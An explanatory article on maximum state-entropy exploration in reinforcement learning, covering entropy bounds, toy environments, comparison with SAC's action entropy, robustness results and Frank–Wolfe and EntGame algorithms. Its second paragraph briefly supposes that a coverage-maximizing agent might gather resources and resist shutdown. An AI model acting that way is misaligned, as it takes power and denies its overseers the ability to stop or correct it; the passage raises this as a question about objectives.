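# State Coverage and Maximum State-Entropy Exploration

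## What does it mean to maximize coverage of reachable states?

Maximum state-entropy exploration trains a reinforcement-learning agent without a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, which a designer ties to some goal, such as points in a game or the distance a simulated robot walks. Here the designer supplies no such reward, and the agent learns to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states, or situations, it can reach. An agent's coverage is how much of this reachable territory it visits and how evenly. Researchers call this reward-free exploration and mostly treat it as preparation, because data from all the reachable states should help the agent learn a task chosen later.

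An agent that tries to visit every state it can reach might also gather resources, keep its options open and resist shutdown. Whether it would depends on exactly what its objective rewards, and the phrase "maximize coverage" leaves much of that unspecified.

### A world of nine rooms

A cart drives around a building with one central room, the hub, and eight side rooms, the leaves. It can drive from the hub into any leaf, but from a leaf it can only return to the hub.

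This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states (the nine rooms), a set of actions (the eight doors of the hub), a starting state (say the hub) and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The rule here involves no chance, but it would if a slippery floor sent the cart through the wrong door one time in ten. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "in the hub, pick a door at random". An episode is one run of limited length, say twenty moves, after which the cart starts again from the hub. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.9, step 10 counts about a third as much as the start.

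The reachable set contains every state that some policy can visit with positive probability from the start. It includes all nine rooms but not a tenth room behind a bricked-up door.

Reward usually comes from a fixed function of the environment, such as one point for finding a parcel in the third leaf. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) contrasts this with intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's earlier experience. For example, an intrinsic reward could give the cart one point for entering a leaf it hasn't yet seen, so the cart would get the point on its first visit to that leaf but not on its second.

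The state-visitation distribution, written d, is the share of time that a policy spends in each state. For a cart that picks doors at random, d is 1/2 for the hub and 1/16 for each leaf. "Share of time" can mean several things, though, and *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) sets the main versions side by side:

- The long-run version follows the policy forever. Mutti and Restelli (2019), in *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies*, use it.
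- The discounted version gives the state at step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early states count for more. This is the choice of Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*.
- The finite-horizon version averages over the steps of an episode of fixed length, as Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, do.

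Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, argue that discounting is poorly suited to exploration because it imposes a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps (100 steps for γ = 0.99), and an explorer should also visit states beyond it. From here on, d means the long-run version, averaged over runs when chance or the policy makes them differ.

### The objective and its ceiling

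Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads. The entropy of d, or state entropy, is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s),

where the sum runs over the states and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A cart stuck in one room has entropy 0. A cart that divides its time equally between two rooms has log 2, or 0.69 nats. The objective that Hazan and colleagues set is to find a policy whose d has the highest possible H(d).

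H(d) is also the average reward per step when the agent receives −log d(s) on each visit to state s, which gives rarely visited states larger rewards. With random doors, the reward is 0.69 nats in the hub and log 16, or 2.77, in each leaf. The cart spends half its time in the hub and half in the leaves, so it averages 1.73 per step. Adamczyk and colleagues use this reward, though they count pairs of states and actions where others count states. The reward changes whenever the policy does. A leaf that gives a large reward because the cart seldom enters it gives a smaller one as soon as the cart learns to go there. Ordinary reward-maximizing methods therefore don't apply directly, so Hazan and colleagues train a sequence of policies and mix them.

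The idea grew out of count-based exploration, in which an agent learning a task earns a bonus for visiting rarely visited states, typically proportional to 1/√N after N visits. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) extended this method to video games, where exact screens rarely recur, by deriving "pseudo-counts" from a model of how probable each screen is. These bonuses fade to zero as the counts grow, and Lee and colleagues observed that training therefore ends without a policy that explores. An objective defined on d itself can produce one.

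How high can H(d) go? The proof takes one line and uses only the fact that the logarithm is concave, which means that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

H(d) = Σ d(s) log(1/d(s)) ≤ log Σ d(s) · (1/d(s)) = log(number of states visited).

The number of states visited can't exceed the number of reachable states, n, so H(d) ≤ log n. Equality in the first step requires 1/d(s) to be the same for every visited state. A policy therefore reaches log n only if it visits all n reachable states equally often. Tom Leinster gives this proof for distributions in general in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020).

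The objective maximizes reachability in the sense that a policy raises H(d) toward its maximum by visiting more of the reachable states and visiting them more evenly. The reachable set doesn't grow, since it already includes every state that any policy could visit. A high H(d) also doesn't guarantee that the agent can return to a chosen state on demand. That ability is closer to empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and a later state.

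### When the dynamics rule out even visits

The ceiling is always attainable if d can be chosen freely, but an agent chooses only its actions, and d also depends on how the environment responds to them. According to Mutti and Restelli, a policy's long-run state distribution is uniform if and only if, for every state, the probabilities of moving into it from all the states (itself included) under that policy sum to 1. They add that in some environments no policy satisfies this condition.

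The nine rooms are such an environment. Each of the eight leaves sends the cart to the hub with probability 1, so the probabilities into the hub add up to 8. Whatever doors the cart picks, every second step is in the hub. The only freedom left is how to divide the other half of its time, and an equal division is best:

H = ½ log 2 + 8 · (1/16) log 16 = log 2 + ½ log 8 = 1.73 nats,

against a ceiling of log 9 = 2.20. (The other versions of d fall further short, because they give extra weight to the start. If the cart begins in the hub, the best discounted entropy at γ = 0.9 is 1.68 nats, and over episodes that last five time steps, the first one in the hub, it is 1.50.)

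The cart can close the gap if it is allowed to wait in a leaf and does so with probability 7/8 at each step. An average stay in a leaf then lasts eight steps for every one step in the hub, the probabilities into every room add up to 1, and the cart reaches an entropy of exactly log 9. The size of the reachable set alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent can cover it evenly, which may depend on whether the agent has a "stay" action. One-way doors also matter, because a room that the agent must leave for good after the first step is reachable, yet its long-run share of the agent's time is zero.

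### Counting in states instead of nats

Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, but its exponential, exp(H), converts it into a number of states. If a distribution is spread evenly over n states, exp(H) equals n. Leinster, following ecologists who measure species diversity this way, calls any measure with this property an effective number. The cart visits nine rooms, but its best entropy of 1.73 nats corresponds to 5.66 states, so its coverage is about as broad as that of an agent that divides its time evenly among five or six rooms.

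Percentages of entropy can be very misleading. In an example from *Entropy and Diversity*, a plague kills 90% of a million equally common species. Entropy drops by only 17%, while the effective number of species drops by 90%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that evenly covers 100,000 of a million states reaches 11.5 of a possible 13.8 nats, or 83% of the maximum entropy.

Papers often report results in this form. *SEMDICE* (2025) introduces an exploration method and compares it with others on simulated robots. It divides a two-dimensional space of observations into a 51 by 51 grid, collects 30,000 samples from a fixed policy and computes the entropy of the visits across cells. The maximum entropy on that grid is log 2601, or 7.86 nats. A policy that scored 7.0 would look nearly perfect on a chart, but its effective number would be about 1,100 cells, or 42% of the grid.

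### Dividing time between separate regions

Suppose the reachable states fall into groups that share no states, and the agent can choose the share of its time, wᵢ, that it spends in each group i. For example, it might pick one of several doors at the start of each run and stay behind it, so that the shares are averages over runs. Let Hᵢ be the highest entropy any policy can achieve inside group i. How should the agent divide its time?

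The chain rule for entropy, which Leinster proves, splits the total into the entropy of the division between groups and the weighted average of the entropies inside them. Since the agent does best to achieve Hᵢ inside every group it uses, only the shares remain open:

H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢHᵢ = Σ wᵢ log(exp(Hᵢ)/wᵢ) ≤ log Σ exp(Hᵢ).

The last step uses the concavity argument again, and equality holds exactly when exp(Hᵢ)/wᵢ is the same for all groups. The best shares are therefore proportional to exp(Hᵢ), and the maximum is log Σ exp(Hᵢ). This expression is called log-sum-exp in machine learning. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives it for arbitrary scores in place of the Hᵢ and shows that it is at least the largest score and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of scores.

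Entropy is highest when each group gets time in proportion to its effective number of states, and the overall effective number is then the sum of the groups' effective numbers. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (Leinster, 2009) gives the same addition rule for groups of species with nothing in common, across a family of diversity measures. For example, suppose an agent can evenly cover each of two regions, one with 45 states and the other with 5. Splitting its time equally between the regions gives an effective number of 30, while spending 90% of it in the larger region and 10% in the smaller gives the full 50.

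A region's best share of the agent's time depends on how evenly the agent can cover its states, so a larger region doesn't always get more. If one door leads to the nine-room building and another to a ring of six rooms that the cart can circle forever, the ring gets slightly more than half the time, because its effective number is 6 and the building's is only 5.66. A single-state region still gets some time, because exp(0) = 1. Next to a region of 99 evenly covered states, its best share is 1%.

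The rule holds only if the agent can freely choose what share of its time to spend in each group. If each of the nine rooms is its own group, the formula assigns each room a ninth of the time, which the building's layout makes impossible.

### Visiting once, visiting evenly, matching a target

People use "coverage" for at least three goals, and an agent can succeed at one while it fails at another.

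The simplest goal is to visit every state once. The cart meets this goal as soon as it enters its eighth leaf, and nothing it does afterwards matters. If it could wait, it could stay in that leaf forever and still have met the goal, with a long-run entropy of zero. Count bonuses run out in a similar way. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct an environment in which the long-run average of such a bonus is zero for every policy, so it can't be used to rank policies. On short runs, visiting every state once and visiting states evenly may coincide. In a small example from *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023), the best trajectory crosses every state once within its first 15 steps.

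H(d) measures how evenly an agent visits states, but it can drop very little when the agent skips one. An agent that spreads its time evenly over 99 of 100 reachable states scores log 99, just 0.01 nats below the maximum of log 100. If the hundredth state is hard to reach, the agent may never learn to reach it, and a later task could depend on that state.

The third goal is to match a target distribution Q. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(d‖Q) = Σ d(s) log(d(s)/Q(s)), which is zero only when d and Q agree. For a uniform Q over n states, it equals log n − H(d), so maximizing entropy is the special case of matching a uniform target. The cart's shortfall of 0.46 nats is therefore its divergence from even coverage. Lee and colleagues prefer the general form because a designer can put prior knowledge into Q. For example, a roboticist might give dangerous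 states little weight in every task.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and reversing its arguments fixes the weakness just described. KL(Q‖d) is infinite whenever d gives zero probability to a state that Q includes, so the agent that covers 99 of 100 states now gets the worst possible score instead of a nearly perfect one. Hazan and colleagues therefore suggest that, when Q is uniform, minimizing KL(Q‖d) may force more even coverage than maximizing entropy does.

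Learning as much as possible about the environment is another aim. Viteri and colleagues describe a three-state world in which one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the world works. Every policy that maximizes discounted state entropy skips that action, moves to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there. Its visits are spread out only when averaged over many runs.

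## How does state entropy differ from randomness in actions?

"Maximum entropy reinforcement learning" usually refers to maximizing action entropy, the randomness of the policy's choice of action in a given state, rather than the state entropy H(d). The agent pursues a task reward while acting as randomly as the task allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the term this way. An agent with the highest possible action entropy can cover its environment badly, and an agent with low action entropy can cover it well.

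### Two bonuses

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SAC for short. With discounting, its objective is

J_action = E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))],

where r is the task reward and π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s. The temperature α sets how much reward a nat of action entropy is worth, and α = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with an objective that has the same reward and a different bonus:

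J_state = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + α H(d),

with d in its discounted version. Without the task reward, only the state entropy is left to maximize.

In *Maximum Entropy RL and Policy Gradients*, Bolland (2026) writes the two bonuses as intrinsic rewards. The first is −log π(a|s), which is large when the agent takes an action it seldom takes in that state. The second is −log d(s), the reward for rarely visited states introduced earlier. The first is much easier to compute because the agent's policy gives π(a|s) directly, whereas d also depends on the environment, so the agent has to estimate it from experience. SAC remains in regular use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies it to a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines, and tunes α automatically while keeping it above zero.

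### A corridor of ten states

An environment has ten states in a row. "Forward" moves the agent to the next state, "back" returns it to the first, and both actions lead from the tenth state to the first. There is no task reward, and d is the long-run state distribution.

Suppose the agent flips a fair coin at every step. Its action entropy is log 2 = 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions, and this policy is the one that maximizes SAC's objective when there is no task reward. But the agent reaches the tenth state only after nine "forwards" in a row. Each state gets half as many visits as the one before it, so the shares are 512/1023, 256/1023 and so on down to 1/1023. The state entropy is 1.38 nats, about the same as if the agent visited only four states, each equally often.

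An agent that always goes forward has an action entropy of zero. It circles through the corridor and spends a tenth of its time in each state, so its state entropy is log 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum possible. It visits the tenth state once every 10 steps, compared with once every 1,023 steps on average for the coin-flipping agent.

The coin-flipper does badly because a single "back" can wipe out nine steps of progress. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, describe another reason that high action entropy may not produce high state entropy. If two of three actions lead to the same state, an agent that picks actions uniformly goes there two-thirds of the time. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the action. This removes the bias toward the state that two actions lead to, but it accounts for only one step. In the corridor,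 coin-flipping also comes within 0.1% of the maximum next-state entropy.

### What action entropy is good for

The bonus has advantages for SAC agents, which have a task. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that it makes an agent explore more widely while giving up on clearly unpromising actions, and that an agent with several equally good actions keeps using all of them. SAC also learned faster than earlier methods on simulated robots, and its results varied little between runs that differed only in their random seeds.

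Keeping several solutions helps when the environment changes after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, then moved the hole by the distance and direction that hurt each policy most. The agent trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the agent trained with it used many routes. Both succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent with the bonus succeeded, and neither succeeded at larger shifts.

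They also proved that the action-entropy objective equals the worst return an adversary could cause by altering the rewards within a certain set. For altered dynamics, they proved only a lower bound, which applies if the agent trains on a modified, "pessimistic" reward that can be hard to compute without a model of the environment. The set of altered dynamics grows with the policy's entropy, so the agent must act more randomly to be protected against more changes. When they pushed a puck off course in the middle of an episode, only the agent with the largest α coped with the larger pushes.

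### Where action entropy misleads

SAC's entropy bonus covers future actions as well as the current one. An agent therefore gains from entering states where it can act randomly without lowering its reward, including states where every action is equally bad.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) isolates this effect in a two-step problem. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and receives +1 if the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it receives −1 whatever it picks.

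An ordinary agent should obviously choose the good state. But for continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, which can be negative. With α = 1, reward plus entropy comes to

- 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 in the good state, where the agent must stay inside an interval of width 0.2;
- −1 + log 2 = −0.31 in the bad state, where it can use the full width of 2.

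With discounting, the policy that exactly maximises SAC's objective favours the bad state, picking the wrong half 57% of the time. In the experiment, SAC had to use a bell-shaped policy, which it centred on the middle of the wrong half. Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO, a standard algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned the right choice.

More training wouldn't help, because the problem is the objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that in any environment with continuous actions, one can insert states after a chosen state to make the best policy under SAC's objective behave in any desired way there. The best policy under the ordinary objective stays the same. Doing this for every state can make the best policy under SAC's objective as bad as the worst policy in the original environment.

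Such constructions are artificial, so the experiments matter more. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse on three that demand precision: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor by setting its four rotor speeds, and walking a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and hopping on one leg. PPO got stuck at the wall because moving straight toward the goal earned an immediate reward, while SAC's randomness took it around the end.

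To check the cause, they trained two estimates of each action's value, one with the entropy bonus and one without. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the estimate with the bonus was highest for steering further off, while the one without it was highest for braking and steering back. They then modified SAC to ignore the bonus in its value estimates wherever the two differed greatly. The scores below are means and standard deviations, and higher is better.

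| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC, bonus ignored where misleading | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement is convincing on the quadrotor but less certain on the vehicle, where scores vary a lot between runs. Automatic tuning of α, which applies one value to all states, helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues don't offer their fix as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates across all actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

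### Which disturbances each kind protects against

State entropy can also be added as a bonus to a task's reward. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) found that this can work better than action entropy alone, though a policy that only maximizes coverage performs the task poorly. Ashlag and colleagues argue that action entropy typically adds noise around one main route, which protects against small disturbances but not against a blocked route. State entropy spreads visits over several good routes.

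Their main theorem concerns an adversary who knows d and alters the rewards within a budget ε. With S states, the worst average reward is

E[r] − ε − α(log S − H(d)).

The adversary does the most damage by cutting rewards in the states where the agent spends the most time, so an agent with even coverage loses only ε. In the corridor with α = 1, the agent that always goes forward has even coverage and loses ε, while the coin-flipper loses ε + 0.92. The corresponding adversary for action entropy exploits only how predictable the agent's actions are within each state.

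The temperature α determines which reward changes the guarantee covers. As α approaches zero, the guarantee covers only changes that lower no state's reward by more than ε. As α grows, it covers any change that lowers the average reward over all states by at most ε, including a large loss in a few states.

For changed transitions, such as a new wall, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the return. They also show that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transitions can equal the worst-case return. If every state gave the same reward, changing the transitions couldn't affect the return, so the bonus would have to be zero. Neither entropy protects against unlucky runs. For any temperature, they construct an environment where the bonus worsens the average of the agent's worst runs by an arbitrarily large amount.

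They tested agents in an 8 by 8 grid and on a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. For each bonus they used the largest weight that cost less than 5% of performance in the original environment. They then changed the environment and ran 200 episodes for each of 25 training runs:

- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents with the state-entropy bonus succeeded significantly more often than the others. The same happened when three blocks stood between the puck and its goal.
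- With seven small obstacles scattered at random, both bonuses helped, and action entropy did slightly better.
- When the goal moved to a random cell, both helped and state entropy helped more.

The blocked-puck result seems to conflict with the findings of Eysenbach and Levine, whose agents often got around a new obstacle in a similar task with action entropy alone. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, since they found robustness only at relatively large values of α, which the 5% limit may have ruled out.

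The state-entropy agents also received an action-entropy bonus because training was unstable without it, which complicates the comparison further. Ashlag and colleagues therefore continued training a trained puck-pushing agent for two million steps with the state-entropy bonus alone. Its action entropy fell sharply but it stayed about as robust, which suggests that its robustness came from state entropy.

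That protection requires a lot of data. The error in an estimate of state entropy shrinks as n^(−1/D) for n runs in a D-dimensional state space, compared with n^(−1/2) for action entropy. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many runs, compared with four times as many for action entropy. The experiments avoided most of this problem by measuring entropy over a few chosen features, such as the puck's two coordinates. Even so, with only four runs per estimate, the advantage over action entropy was no longer clear. Performance in the original environment barely changed, so a developer who tested only there wouldn't notice.

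Estimating entropy from too few runs can also produce the wrong behaviour. With a single run, the best policy is to take the longest route to the goal every time, which visits many states but leaves the agent no alternative if that route is blocked.

### Counting states and actions together

A third option is to maximize the entropy of state-action pairs. By the chain rule, this equals the state entropy plus the average action entropy over the states the agent visits. In the corridor, the policy that maximizes this sum goes forward with a probability between 69% and 89%, depending on the state.

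| Policy in the corridor | State entropy | Average action entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1.38 | 0.69 | 2.07 |
| Always go forward | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Maximize the sum | 2.18 | 0.48 | 2.66 |

Trying every action in every state shows the agent what each action does. An agent that always goes forward never learns where "back" leads, so its data are useless for a later task that rewards going back from the second state. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) make this point with a similar five-state corridor in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*. They maximize a variant of entropy that penalizes neglected state-action pairs more heavily, and calculate that the resulting policy needs an average of about 43 samples to cover all ten pairs.

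Adding action entropy makes the agent's coverage of the states less even. In the ten-state corridor, the effective number of states drops from 10 to 8.9, and the tenth state gets 4% of the agent's time instead of 10%. The agent also tries redundant actions, such as both exits from the tenth state, which lead to the same place. For changed transitions, Ashlag and colleagues show that adding action entropy at the same temperature gives a weaker guarantee over the same set of changes, though they don't claim that either bound is tight.

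Bolland also argues that the discounted version mostly encourages exploration in the first steps of a run. He proposes rewarding the entropy of future states and actions from each point onward. The maximum occupancy principle likewise rewards the randomness of an agent's whole future path.

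## How is a maximum-state-entropy policy computed, and with what guarantees?

The reward −log d(s) changes with the policy, so an agent that plans only for the reward's current values can end up with worse coverage than before.

Suppose a cart can drive from a hub into a left room or a right room, and in either room it can wait or return to the hub. It currently spends the least time in the right room, which therefore gives the largest reward. The best policy for that reward is to enter the right room and wait there forever, which has an entropy of zero. Under this policy, the right room's reward drops to zero and the rewards for the hub and the left room become infinite. If the agent then recomputes the reward and plans again, it leaves the right room for good. Adamczyk and colleagues saw oscillations in methods that alternate between measuring d and planning for the resulting reward, and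 had to blend each new reward with the old ones to get stable results.

### Concave in the distribution, not in the policy

Entropy is a concave function of d, which means that the average of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. The distributions that an agent can achieve also form a convex set, so the average of two achievable distributions is achievable. To see why, let d(s,a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. In the discounted version that Hazan and colleagues use, non-negative numbers d(s,a) come from some policy exactly when every state s satisfies

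Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is what flows into s from the start and from other states. These equations are linear, so averaging two solutions gives another.

Any local maximum of a concave function over a convex set is also a global maximum. If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a standard solver can therefore find the best d. Dividing d(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s then gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

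In a large environment, the designer usually has to represent the policy with a neural network and adjust the action probabilities directly. H(d) isn't concave in those probabilities, as Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example. Another six-state environment also shows this. The agent starts at the top, moves left or right to one of two middle states, then left or right again to one of three bottom states, where it stays. Both middle states can lead to the central bottom state.

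One policy goes left first with probability 2/3. From the left middle state it goes left or right with equal probability, and from the right middle state it always goes right. It reaches each bottom state with probability 1/3, so its long-run entropy is log 3 = 1.099 nats. Its mirror image has the same entropy. But averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the bottom states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.082 nats.

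The agent can combine the two policies without this loss by flipping a coin once, at the start of the run, to choose a policy and then following it throughout. The resulting d is exactly the average of the two policies' distributions.

### Adding one policy at a time

Hazan and colleagues build such a mixture with the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for maximizing a concave function over a convex set. At each step, the method approximates the function by a linear one at the current point, finds the point in the set that maximizes this linear function, and moves part of the way there. A linear function of d is an average reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can do this maximization.

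Let R be the objective, such as entropy. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the mixture's distribution d, with an error of at most ε₀ in any state.
2. Give each state a fixed reward equal to the gradient of R at that estimate, which is the rate at which R would rise if d(s) increased. For entropy this is −log d(s) − 1, and the −1 makes no difference to planning.
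3. Find a policy whose average reward is within ε₁ of the best possible. Any reinforcement-learning method can serve as this planner.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply the weights of the old ones by 1 − η.

The output is the final mixture. (With discounting, some single policy that looks only at the current state has the same d.)

Here are two rounds for the cart with two side rooms, using η = 0.2 and the long-run version of d, averaged over runs. At first the cart never waits, and it picks the left door 60% of the time.

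| | Hub | Left room | Right room | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.030 |
| Reward in round 1 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.61 | |
| Share after round 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.077 |
| Reward in round 2 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 1.02 | |
| Share after round 2 | 0.320 | 0.392 | 0.288 | 1.090 |

In round 1 the best plan is to wait in the right room, which earns 1.61 per step. Driving back and forth between the hub and the right room would earn only 1.15. The new policy gets a weight of 0.2, so the right room's share becomes 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 = 0.36. That makes the left room the most rewarding, and round 2 adds the policy of waiting there.

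Both added policies have zero entropy, yet the mixture's entropy is now within 0.01 nats of the maximum, log 3 = 1.099. A third round would add "wait in the right room" again and lower the entropy to 1.075. With a fixed η, the entropy eventually hovers near the maximum, so η must be small for an accurate result.

### Why the mixture converges

The proof requires R to be concave and β-smooth, with a gradient of size at most B. Here β-smooth means roughly that the gradient changes at most β times as much as d does. Let gₜ be the amount by which R for the best achievable distribution d* exceeds R for the mixture after t rounds.

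- Since R is smooth, adding a policy with weight η raises R by at least η times the gain in average reward, minus ηˢβ for the curvature that the linear approximation ignores, where s = 2.
- The planner's policy earns at least as much average reward as d* would, apart from estimation and planning errors that total at most 2βε₀ + ε₁.
- Since R is concave, it never rises above its linear approximation. Moving all the way to d* would therefore gain at least gₜ in average reward.

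Together these give

gₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η)gₜ + η(2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ).

Each round removes a fraction η of the gap, and the errors add a little back. After T rounds the gap is at most B·exp(−ηT) + 2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ. To bring it below a desired ε, Hazan and colleagues set ε₁ = 0.1ε and ε₀ = η = 0.1ε/β, and run

T ≥ (10β/ε) log(10B/ε)

rounds. Each round calls the planner once. For given β and B, the number of planning calls therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, though each call may take longer in a larger environment.

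The same argument applies to other concave functions of d. Maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex, so researchers call the general problem convex reinforcement learning, or a convex Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the function is linear. Matching d to a target distribution by minimizing KL divergence is another case.

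### What entropy costs

Entropy itself doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Its gradient, −log d(s) − 1, goes to infinity as d(s) approaches zero, so no finite β or B exists. Hazan and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = −Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ),

which differs from H(d) by at most Sσ, where S is the number of states. Its smoothness constant is 2/σ. To keep the difference small, σ must shrink as S grows, and that makes β grow in proportion to S. With σ = 0.05ε/S, the guarantee for true entropy needs

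T ≥ (400S/ε²) log(10 log S/ε)

rounds, so the number of states is back in the bound.

For three states and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 84 million rounds. The cart got that close in two rounds, though it started from a good policy. The bound shows that the method works in every environment, but it is a poor estimate of how many rounds the method needs.

If the agent doesn't know the environment, it also has to learn the transitions. Hazan and colleagues treat a state as known once the agent has tried every action there enough times, and give unknown states the maximum reward. A plan computed this way is either nearly optimal or likely to take the agent into an unknown state, where it learns something. The agent keeps its transition counts from round to round, since only the reward changes. With A actions, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the maximum entropy is, ignoring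 constants and logarithms,

S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶.

Halving ε multiplies the second term by 64. For an objective that is already smooth, that term is β³/ε³ instead.

### Tests on simulated robots

Hazan and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They used simulations of MountainCar (a car in a valley), Pendulum, and Ant (a four-legged robot). The agents minimized KL(uniform‖d), the measure that heavily penalizes missed states, instead of maximizing entropy directly.

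For MountainCar and Pendulum, the researchers divided the two-dimensional state space into grids of 10 by 9 and 8 by 8 cells, respectively, and counted visits to each cell. They reduced Ant's 29-dimensional state to seven dimensions: the robot's x and y position and five random combinations of the rest. The planner used the full state, but the density estimate, and therefore the reward, used only the reduced one.

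Even the reduced grid has 16² × 15⁵ cells, or about 194 million. Each estimate came from ten runs of 10,000 steps, so it could include at most 0.05% of them.

Entropy rose steadily in all three systems as the mixtures grew. Ant also reached more distinct x–y positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 executions. The method was compared only with a random agent, so the results don't show whether it explores better than other exploration methods. The theorem doesn't cover these runs because the planners were standard deep-learning methods (SAC for Ant) with no guarantee of finding a nearly optimal policy.

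### Exploration as a prediction game

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, reduced the number of episodes by treating the problem as a game. A forecaster predicts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and a sampler chooses the agent's policy and earns more for visiting pairs that the forecaster thought unlikely. For a single time step, the value of the game is

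max over d, min over q, of Σ d(s,a) log(1/q(s,a)),

where q is the forecast. The best forecast for any d is d itself, which leaves the sampler with the entropy of d. The sampler therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest entropy.

Their algorithm, EntGame, plays this game one episode at a time. The forecast is the share of past visits to each pair, after adding one fictitious visit to every pair. The sampler plans a policy for the reward log(1/q) plus a bonus for transitions with little data. The agent then runs that policy for one episode and updates the counts. The final output is an equal mixture of the policies from all episodes.

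The fictitious visits keep the reward finite, so entropy needs no separate smoothing. EntGame also doesn't have to measure each mixture accurately before planning again, because it needs only the average over all the policies, which it can estimate from one episode of each.

A second algorithm, RegEntGame, learns a model of the transitions in advance and gives the sampler an action-entropy bonus. The bonus makes planning less sensitive to model errors, because the loss from a small error in the estimated action values grows with the square of that error. An error of about √ε therefore keeps the loss to about ε, and reaching that accuracy takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε.

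The table gives the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε, again without constants and logarithmic factors. L is the number of steps in an episode. Tiapkin and colleagues converted the older bound to this episodic setting.

| Algorithm | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | L⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| EntGame | L⁴S²A/ε² + LSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | L²SA/ε² + L⁸S⁴A/ε |

Halving ε now takes at most about four times as many episodes instead of up to 64 times. (The L² for RegEntGame may be too low, since the same theorem requires a number of game rounds proportional to L³.)

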